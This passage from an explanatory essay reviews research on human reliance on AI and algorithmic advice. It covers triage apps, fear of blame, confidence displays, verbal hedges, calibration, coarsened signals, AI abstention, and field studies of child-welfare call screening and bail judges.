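Better advice can still help. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (2025), Kopka, Wang and colleagues asked 600 people in Germany to judge how urgent a real patient's symptoms were, before and after seeing advice. With advice from Ada, a symptom-checker app, the share of correct answers rose from 53.2% to 64.5%. With advice from ChatGPT, it stayed about the same (54.8% before and 54.2% after). The researchers had obtained the advice in advance, so poor questions from participants can't explain the difference. In separate interviews, Kopka and colleagues found that people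 tended to treat a case as more urgent and see a doctor when the advice contradicted their own view. This is close to the rule of acting on the more alarming estimate, and much safer than discounting the advice regardless of whether it suggests more or less urgency.

### Fear of blame

Doctors and nurses also have to consider what will happen to them if they override the software and turn out to be wrong. Wanting to look skilled can lead workers to override an algorithm, but fear of blame pushes them to follow it. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, show how this fear can make decisions worse even if everyone understands the algorithm perfectly.

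In their model, a person chooses between a safe action, such as ordering a test, and a risky one, such as sending the patient home. She and the algorithm each have information the other lacks. Her employer cares only about the costs of the two errors, so it wants her to use the threshold c_O / (c_O + c_U). She cares about those costs too, but suffers an extra personal loss if she departs from the algorithm's recommendation and makes an error.

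Suppose the software recommends escalating a patient, and the extra loss for wrongly letting him wait is b_U. Her threshold becomes

c_O / (c_O + c_U + b_U)

With the 19-to-1 ratio and an extra loss of 20, this is 1 / 40 = 2.5%. If the software recommends waiting and the extra loss for a needless escalation is b_O, her threshold is

(c_O + b_O) / (c_O + c_U + b_O)

With an extra loss of 1, this is 2 / 21, or about 9.5%. She now lets patients with an 8% risk wait because the software recommended waiting, and escalates patients with a 3% risk because it recommended escalating. These probabilities already account for what the recommendation tells her about the patient, so she changes her decisions only to protect herself.

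Suppose the software recommends escalation for 1,000 patients whose risk, given everything the nurse knows, is 3%. Letting them wait would cost 30 × 19 = 570 units, but she escalates them all at a cost of 970. For another 1,000 patients, whose risk is 8%, the software recommends waiting. Escalating them would cost 920, but she lets them wait at a cost of 1,520. In both groups she follows the software and doesn't use the information that only she has. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that this effect can make a recommendation worse than none.

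They expect the pressure to be stronger when the algorithm advises more care. A doctor who orders an unnecessary test may annoy an insurer, but one who sends a patient home against the algorithm's advice may face a malpractice suit if the patient dies. To defend herself, she has to show that she followed accepted practice, and a recommendation on file makes that harder. This would mainly produce over-triage. It would also make reliance a misleading measure of trust, since staff might follow the software closely only to protect themselves from lawsuits.

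Blame matters most when a case is hard. The nurse has little to fear from overriding the software when she is almost certain of the right answer, but when she could easily be wrong whatever she does, agreeing with it at least protects her from blame. Showing her that a prediction is uncertain may therefore fail to reduce her reliance on it in the cases where her own observations could help.

The extra losses in the model are assumptions, and their size in real hospitals would depend on the law and on how managers treat mistakes. If courts punished doctors for accepting a bad recommendation without question, the extra loss would come from following the software, and the thresholds would move the other way. A doctor who then relied less on the software would be protecting herself, just as she was when she obeyed it, so neither behavior would be good evidence of the prediction's quality.

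McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that the software could less often give the recommendation that people are afraid to override, or give none in borderline cases. A hospital might show "escalate" above 10% and "wait" below 2%, and leave the nurse to decide in between. They prove that some arrangement of this kind does at least as well as the human or the algorithm alone, provided that nobody blames the nurse for what she does when the software gives no recommendation. If the software normally shows a probability, hiding it in borderline cases withholds information. In a hospital where staff didn't fear blame, that would do harm and no good, so the hospital should show the nurse the probability, such as 12%, and let her decide how much weight to give it.

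## Whether people rely less in the right cases

A hospital that shows its nurses a 12% risk and leaves the decision to them assumes they will use the number well. That means relying less on the software where their own judgment is better and continuing to follow it elsewhere. In many experiments, researchers have shown people an AI's uncertainty and measured how often they followed its advice. Far fewer experiments show which advice people stopped following and whether their decisions improved.

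Relying less on software when it is unsure doesn't always improve decisions. If the software is right in about 60% of those cases and a nurse is right in about 50%, she will make more mistakes by trusting her own judgment than by following the software.

### Confidence scores

In a 2020 study by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, participants guessed whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, with help from a model. When participants could see the model's confidence in each prediction, they followed its high-confidence predictions more often than its low-confidence ones, but their decisions were no better overall. According to Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, this was because the cases that were hard for the model were also hard for people.

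Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023) got a better result in *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*. They asked 445 people to judge someone's income, credit risk or chance of passing a course, and told them after each of 40 cases whether they had been right. Some participants had no AI, some saw only its prediction, and some also saw how uncertain the prediction was. Those who saw the uncertainty were the most accurate, though the difference between them and people who saw only the prediction was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). A second experiment, with 600 people, found no difference between four ways of displaying uncertainty. Everyone in it saw uncertainty in some form, so it doesn't test whether showing uncertainty helps.

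The uncertainty estimates people saw were also better than a hospital could count on. Marusich and colleagues used the correct answers to make sure the estimates were good before showing them to anyone, and they say the method isn't meant for real use.

A common explanation for these mixed results is that seeing the AI's uncertainty helps only people who know something the AI doesn't, because they have something better to rely on when the AI is unsure. This fits the 2020 result, but participants in the 2023 experiment improved even though they had exactly the same information as their AI.

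*Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge* (Vasudevanallur Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues, 2023) provides a more direct test. In the study, 201 people identified plants and animals in photographs by choosing among six labels. They first answered alone, then saw the AI's ranking of the labels and answered again. About half also saw the probability the AI gave each label.

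| | Correct before seeing the AI's ranking | Correct with the ranking | Correct with the ranking and probabilities | AI's first choice correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plants | 27% | 46% | 53% | 58% |
| Animals | 48% | 59% | 63% | 62% |

Participants said they knew more about animals than plants. If the probabilities had worked by helping people judge when to use their own knowledge, they should have helped more with animals. Instead, they seem to have helped more with plants, and only that gain was statistically significant. Participants who rated their knowledge highly also didn't gain more accuracy from the probabilities than others. These results don't support the idea that uncertainty information works by drawing on people's private knowledge, but the test is weak because the two gains may not really differ, participants rated their own knowledge, and few of them knew much about plants.

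Showing uncertainty may instead have encouraged people to follow the AI when it was confident. In both 2023 papers, participants who saw recommendations without uncertainty did worse on average than the AI, so following it more often would have helped them even if they had no information that the AI lacked. In the first experiment by Marusich and colleagues, only seven of the 148 participants who saw uncertainty beat the AI, compared with two of the 150 who saw only its prediction. Neither paper reports how often people followed the AI at each level of confidence, so this explanation remains a guess.

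In the nurse's hundred disputes, the software was right about 80% of the patients it rated with high confidence and 40% of the rest. Following 60% of its ratings at random gave her 52.8 correct decisions. Suppose the confidence levels lead her to follow 90% of the high-confidence ratings, and she still follows 60% of the others. She would then make 63.6 correct decisions. If she also followed only 30% of the low-confidence ratings, she would make 66. Most of the improvement comes from relying more on the high-confidence ratings, and her overall reliance rises from 60% to 66%.

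Medical staff may respond differently from online volunteers. In *Uncertainty-Awareness in AI-Augmented Decision-Making*, Jaki, Jussupow and Benlian (2025) gave 101 healthcare professionals and advanced medical students diagnostic advice from an AI, with no, moderate or high levels of uncertainty information. Both the moderate and high levels improved participants' understanding of the AI and their cognitive load, and these improvements were linked to more appropriate reliance. More information wasn't clearly better, and Jaki and colleagues recommend a moderate amount. This evidence of how uncertainty information might improve reliance is less persuasive than a direct increase in correct diagnoses would be.

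### "I'm not sure, but..."

Chatbots can express doubt in words instead of numbers. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions that few could have answered from memory. Everyone could search the internet, and most also saw answers from an AI search engine, which got half of the questions wrong. For some participants, half of the AI's answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me that", while for others the hedges were impersonal, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

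First-person hedges reduced agreement with the AI from 80.9% to 74.8% and raised accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%. Impersonal hedges had similar but smaller effects that could have been due to chance.

| | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78% | 65% |
| AI without hedges | 89% | 33% |
| AI with first-person hedges on half of its answers | 90% | 48% |

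People therefore reduced their reliance mainly when the AI was wrong. This is surprising because Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than the others. The hedges probably prompted people to check. Participants reported doing their own search for 34% of answers with a first-person hedge and 23% of answers without one. Like the nurse's blood test, a search helps people reject the wrong answers in particular, even when the warnings are unrelated to accuracy. A nurse who could only choose between the software's opinion and her own might not benefit from such a vague warning.

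Adding hedges to the AI's answers didn't make it worth using. People without the AI were right 74.2% of the time, slightly more often than those who saw the hedged answers. They also finished faster than people who saw the answers without hedges.

The results might also look worse with a more accurate AI. In the first-person group, hedging an answer raised accuracy by about eight points when the answer was wrong and lowered it by about three when it was right. Impersonal hedges raised accuracy by about 15 points on wrong answers and lowered it by about 12 on right ones. If those effects stayed the same for an AI that was right 80% of the time, adding a first-person hedge to a randomly chosen answer would lower accuracy by about one point on average, and adding an impersonal one would lower it by about six.

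Participants also seem to have interpreted the two kinds of hedge differently. When asked why the AI expressed uncertainty, 21% of those who saw first-person hedges cited the AI's own limitations, compared with 7% of those who saw impersonal ones. Those who saw impersonal hedges were more likely to mention conflicting information or a hard question. This resembles the difference between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Someone who attributes the uncertainty to the AI's limitations has more reason to look for an answer elsewhere.

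### When the displayed confidence is wrong

A warning that people can't check has to appear on the answers that are likely to be wrong. Poelitz and colleagues tested this with recorded conversations from a puzzle game, in which a person describes a piece and an AI tries to pick it out from 24 similar ones. The person can't see which piece the AI chose. The researchers had 210 people read the conversations and decide whether to accept each of the AI's choices or challenge it, for example by asking for an explanation. The AI had picked the right piece only 36% of the time.

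One group saw the AI's original messages, which were often vague. For three other groups, the researchers added a precise description of the piece the AI had chosen. One of these three also saw hedges on about half of the wrong choices and none of the right ones, which was possible only because the researchers knew the answers. Another of the three saw hedges wherever the AI's estimate of its uncertainty was high. The last column combines the acceptance rates with the AI's 36% success rate.

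| What people saw | Right choices accepted | Wrong choices accepted | Right choices accepted or wrong ones challenged, as a share of all choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original messages | 79% | 78% | 43% |
| Precise descriptions | 79% | 57% | 56% |
| Descriptions, with hedges on known errors | 74% | 36% | 67% |
| Descriptions, with hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% | 54% |

Hedges on known errors lowered acceptance mainly of the AI's wrong choices. Compared with descriptions alone, the AI's own hedges lowered acceptance of right choices by about 18 points and of wrong choices by only seven. People responded to the hedges as intended, but the AI's uncertainty estimates were no better than chance at separating right from wrong choices in these recordings. The precise descriptions helped much more because they let people check the AI's choice against what they had asked for.

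Making a model's confidence match its average success rate doesn't solve this problem. Across a larger set of moves, the model GPT-4.1 assigned its choices an average probability of 97% but was right only 53% of the time. Poelitz and colleagues rescaled the probabilities to average 53%. When a right choice was compared with a wrong one, the right one had the higher original probability about 64% of the time and the higher rescaled probability about 62% of the time. Rescaling therefore removed the overconfidence without helping people tell which choices to doubt.

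*Too Sure for Our Own Good*, by Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, tested AI advice whose stated confidence was sometimes misleading. The 184 participants first tried 20 logic puzzles alone, then saw answers from a simulated AI that was right half the time and showed high, medium or low confidence. The advice raised participants' accuracy by 20 percentage points when right answers came with high confidence or wrong answers with low confidence, but by only two points when the confidence was reversed.

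Participants often rejected correct advice when the AI gave it with low confidence. Those who had started with a wrong answer were more likely to switch than to stay when the AI offered the right one with high confidence, but much more likely to stay when it did so with low confidence. When the AI was wrong but highly confident, some participants gave up a right answer, though they kept it more often than not.

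Fregosi and colleagues call the first kind of advice "calibrated" and the second "miscalibrated", but even a calibrated model is wrong on about one in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what happens when a model's confidence is misleading in a particular case than of the effects of miscalibration. Everyone also saw the same puzzles with the same advice in the same order, so some of the 18-point difference may come from the puzzles themselves.

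Fregosi and colleagues cite Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, who found in 2022 that making an AI look more confident than it was could improve people's decisions. If people give good advice too little weight, exaggerated confidence can compensate. But it would also make them follow the AI's mistakes more closely, and hospital staff who found out about the exaggeration might be reluctant to believe any later confidence figure.

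### Calibrated confidence that still misleads

Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez, in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023), proved that even perfectly calibrated confidence can be hard to use well. For some calibrated models, the best policy does not always give more weight to a higher confidence figure from the AI, because the figure's meaning depends on what the person already thinks. A sensible person, though, would assume that a higher figure should always count for more.

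Suppose triage software gives 100 patients a 40% chance of being urgent and another 100 a 60% chance, and both figures are exactly right. A nurse is worried about some patients in each group.

| Software's figure | Urgent, among patients who worry the nurse | Urgent, among the others | Urgent overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 18 of 20 (90%) | 22 of 80 (28%) | 40 of 100 |
| 60% | 33 of 50 (66%) | 27 of 50 (54%) | 60 of 100 |

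When the software's figure is 60%, the nurse is usually worried about a high fever, which the software has already counted, but when it is 40%, she is usually worried about a grey face, which the software can't detect. If two patients worry her and only one bed is left, it should go to the one with the lower figure. A nurse who assumed that a higher figure always means a worse case would give the bed to the other patient. She could learn to do better, but only by keeping track of how her worries and the software's figures combine.

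As a remedy, the same paper proposes calibrating the AI separately for each level of the person's own confidence. In the example, the nurse would first record whether she was worried, and the software would then show 90% or 66% for the patients who worried her. Higher figures would again mean higher risk, so she could safely rely more on the software as its figure rose. This requires the nurse to record her view before seeing the software's figure, and the hospital to collect enough past cases to learn how her worry relates to patients' risk.

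Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez tested the idea on people in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025), using an online card game. Participants did better when the AI's confidence aligned with their own in this way, and adjusting the AI's figures to improve the alignment improved their results. The gains might be smaller in a hospital, because the designers of a card game control exactly what the player and the AI can see, while a nurse's worry can mean different things from one month to the next.

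### Showing less

If people misuse a probability, an organisation could give them something simpler. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) tested this in *Calibrated Coarsening* with 149 loan specialists, who averaged 12 years of experience. The specialists read real loan applications and earned 10 cents for each correct decision, which meant approving a loan that the borrower repaid on time or refusing one that the borrower didn't. They judged some applications without AI, some with the AI's estimate of the chance of repayment, and others knowing only whether that estimate was above a cut-off of 30%, 50% or 70%.

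Specialists were most accurate with the 50% cut-off. Their accuracy was four percentage points higher than with the full estimate and six points higher than with no AI. They also decided about 7% faster than with the full estimate.

Surprisingly, people can do better with less information. Suppose the AI gives an applicant a 55% chance of repaying, and the specialist's own impression is 40%. She has read the same facts as the AI, so her impression adds nothing, but she treats it as separate evidence and averages the two. She gets 47.5%, which is below the 50% needed for approval, and refuses a loan she should have approved. If she knows only that the AI's estimate is above 50%, and such estimates average 75%, she averages 75% with her 40%, gets 57.5%, and approves the loan.

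Hiding the number can also cause errors. If the AI's estimate is 95% and her own is 20%, the average is again 57.5%, so she would approve the loan if she saw the full figure. If she saw only "above 50%", her average would be 47.5% and she would refuse. The simpler signal improves her decisions overall only if it prevents errors more often than it causes them, or if the errors it prevents are more costly.

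In theory, the best cut-off is usually close to the threshold probability, the point at which someone who had only the AI's estimate would change their decision. The threshold was 50% here because both errors were equally bad. The triage nurse, whose threshold was 5%, would see only whether a patient's risk was above or below 5%.

The loan specialists had no useful information that the AI lacked, so they risked making a mistake whenever they disagreed with it. The simpler signal helped by making them follow the AI more closely where they would have been wrong to overrule it, even if they got no better at spotting its errors. A nurse who notices that a patient's face is grey, however, may know something the AI doesn't. If she is told only that the risk is "below 5%", it might be 4.9%, in which case what she has seen should change her decision, or 0.1%, in which case it might not. The argument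 for showing her the full probability assumes that she will use it well, but the experienced loan specialists often didn't.

The AI could also withhold some of its ratings. In the nurse's hundred disputes, withholding the 40 low-confidence ratings would help her as much as overruling them did. But it could change how she treats the ratings she still receives.

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) studied this in an experiment where 455 people made eight personal finance decisions. About half received AI advice on all eight. The rest read that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, and it gave no advice on two of the first six decisions. The researchers chose those two at random, so leaving them out didn't improve the average quality of the advice. On the last two decisions, everyone received advice of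 the same quality.

| On the last two decisions | AI always advised | AI had sometimes stayed silent |
|---|---|---|
| Advice accepted by people who considered themselves financially expert | 38% | 53% |
| Advice accepted by everyone else | 73% | 68% |

The effect of silence clearly differed between the two groups, but the five-point fall among people who didn't consider themselves experts could easily be due to chance. Wolczynski and colleagues think self-described experts find it tiring to keep comparing an AI's advice with their own opinions, and that occasional silence gives them a rest.

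The comparison may make silence look slightly better than it is. On the two decisions where one AI said nothing, the other recommended a different option that was also good, even to people who had already chosen well. Some of the self-described experts may have been reacting to these pointless corrections.

Accepting advice didn't always improve a decision. Each decision had two equally good options, and on the last two decisions the AI recommended a good option that the participant hadn't chosen. Participants who had already picked the other good option gained nothing by switching. But exploratory results suggest that silence led self-described experts to accept more of the advice that would have helped them. The same policy may make some people more receptive and others less receptive, so a hospital that tests such software only on its newest nurses could misjudge how its senior nurses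 will respond.

### Overrides at work

Field evidence is scarcer, and some of it shows people ignoring the AI altogether, which avoids its errors but also loses its help. Wolczynski and colleagues cite a study of radiologists by Lebovitz and colleagues, in which professionals in two of three departments stopped using the AI's input because they found it too burdensome.

When people override only some recommendations, it is hard to tell whether they override the right ones, because the decision often determines which outcomes anyone can observe. A bank that denies a loan can't learn whether the applicant would have repaid it. A court can't observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

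Suppose a loan officer overrides a model 200 times. In 100 cases the model recommends refusal and she approves, and 70 of those borrowers repay. In the other 100 the model recommends approval and she refuses, so nobody knows how many would have repaid. If both kinds of error cost the same, her approvals produce 70 correct decisions where the model would have made 30, a gain of 40. If 60 of the people she refused would have repaid, her refusals produce 20 fewer correct decisions than the model would have made, and she is still ahead by 20 overall. If 80 would have repaid, her refusals produce 60 fewer, and the bank would have done better by always following the model.

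The bank can't tell whether the applicants she refused would have repaid just by looking at similar applicants she approved. She may have refused people because of something that isn't in the file, such as an evasive answer about a job. If her suspicion was sound, the people she refused were riskier than the approved applicants with similar files, and the comparison would make her overrides look worse than they were.

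#### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova avoided some of this difficulty in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers who take calls about possible child abuse or neglect use a risk score from software to help decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault had made the software miscalculate some of its inputs, so some of the scores workers saw were wrong. The researchers could compare these with the scores the software should have shown.

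Call workers were less likely to follow the software's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. No warning appeared on the screen, but the workers had other information to go on, including what callers told them and the family's records.

The corrected score let the researchers judge the workers' decisions without knowing what happened to each child. But this comparison only shows that the decisions were closer to what the software would have recommended if it had been working properly. The software can be wrong even when it works properly, and these results don't show whether workers could spot those errors too.

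#### Judges who overrule an algorithm

Bail judges are a much less encouraging example. In a study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 90% of the judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it. To reach that figure, the researchers had to estimate what detained defendants would have done if released. They could do this because the courts assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so different judges saw similar defendants but released different shares of them.

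Suppose some judges release almost everyone, and 30% of the people they release miss court or commit a crime. The rate for all defendants is probably close to that. Another judge releases 80 of 100 similar defendants, and 20 of those 80 miss court or commit a crime. If she had released all 100, about 30 would have done so, which means about ten of the 20 she detained would have. Nobody can say which ten, but this is enough to judge her decisions as a group. The estimate depends on how closely the most lenient judges' results match what would happen if everyone were released.

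For 90% of judges, overrides were no better than random. Like the nurse who overrules 40 ratings without knowing which are weak, these judges showed what Guo and colleagues call discrimination loss. The other 10% beat the algorithm when they overrode it. Angelova and colleagues found signs that these judges made more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked and overreacted less to striking events. An average over all judges would have hidden this group, and a ban on overrides would have prevented its good decisions as well as the other judges' bad ones.

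#### Showing an algorithm to a court at random

A later field experiment had different results. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues used a randomised trial at a court in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge saw a risk-assessment tool's recommendations in only some cases, chosen at random, before deciding whether to require cash bail.

Random assignment lets researchers compare errors without knowing what any one detained defendant would have done if released. To simplify, suppose each group has 1,000 defendants and a judge either releases or detains each one. Without the tool, the judge releases 700 people, of whom 560 stay out of trouble. With it, the judge releases 720, of whom 565 do. Because the groups are alike, each contains about the same number of people who would have stayed out of trouble if released. The judge with the tool has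 therefore wrongly detained five fewer of them. But 155 of the people released with the tool get into trouble, compared with 140 without it, so the tool has caused ten more errors overall.

In the actual trial, the recommendations didn't measurably improve the accuracy of the judge's decisions. The researchers also estimated that always following the tool would have led to worse decisions than the judge made. The judge therefore seems to have been right to ignore some of its advice, whereas most judges in the earlier study would have made better decisions by following their algorithm. These findings don't contradict each other, because the courts and algorithms were different.

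This method evaluates the policy of showing the tool but can't identify which individual overrides were mistakes. To find those, an organisation could occasionally follow a recommendation that its employee would have overruled and record the result. A bank could do this with a few small loans. A hospital could have a doctor see some patients whom the software rated urgent but nurses would have kept waiting. It couldn't ethically do the reverse and keep patients waiting when nurses suspected an emergency, just to test the software.
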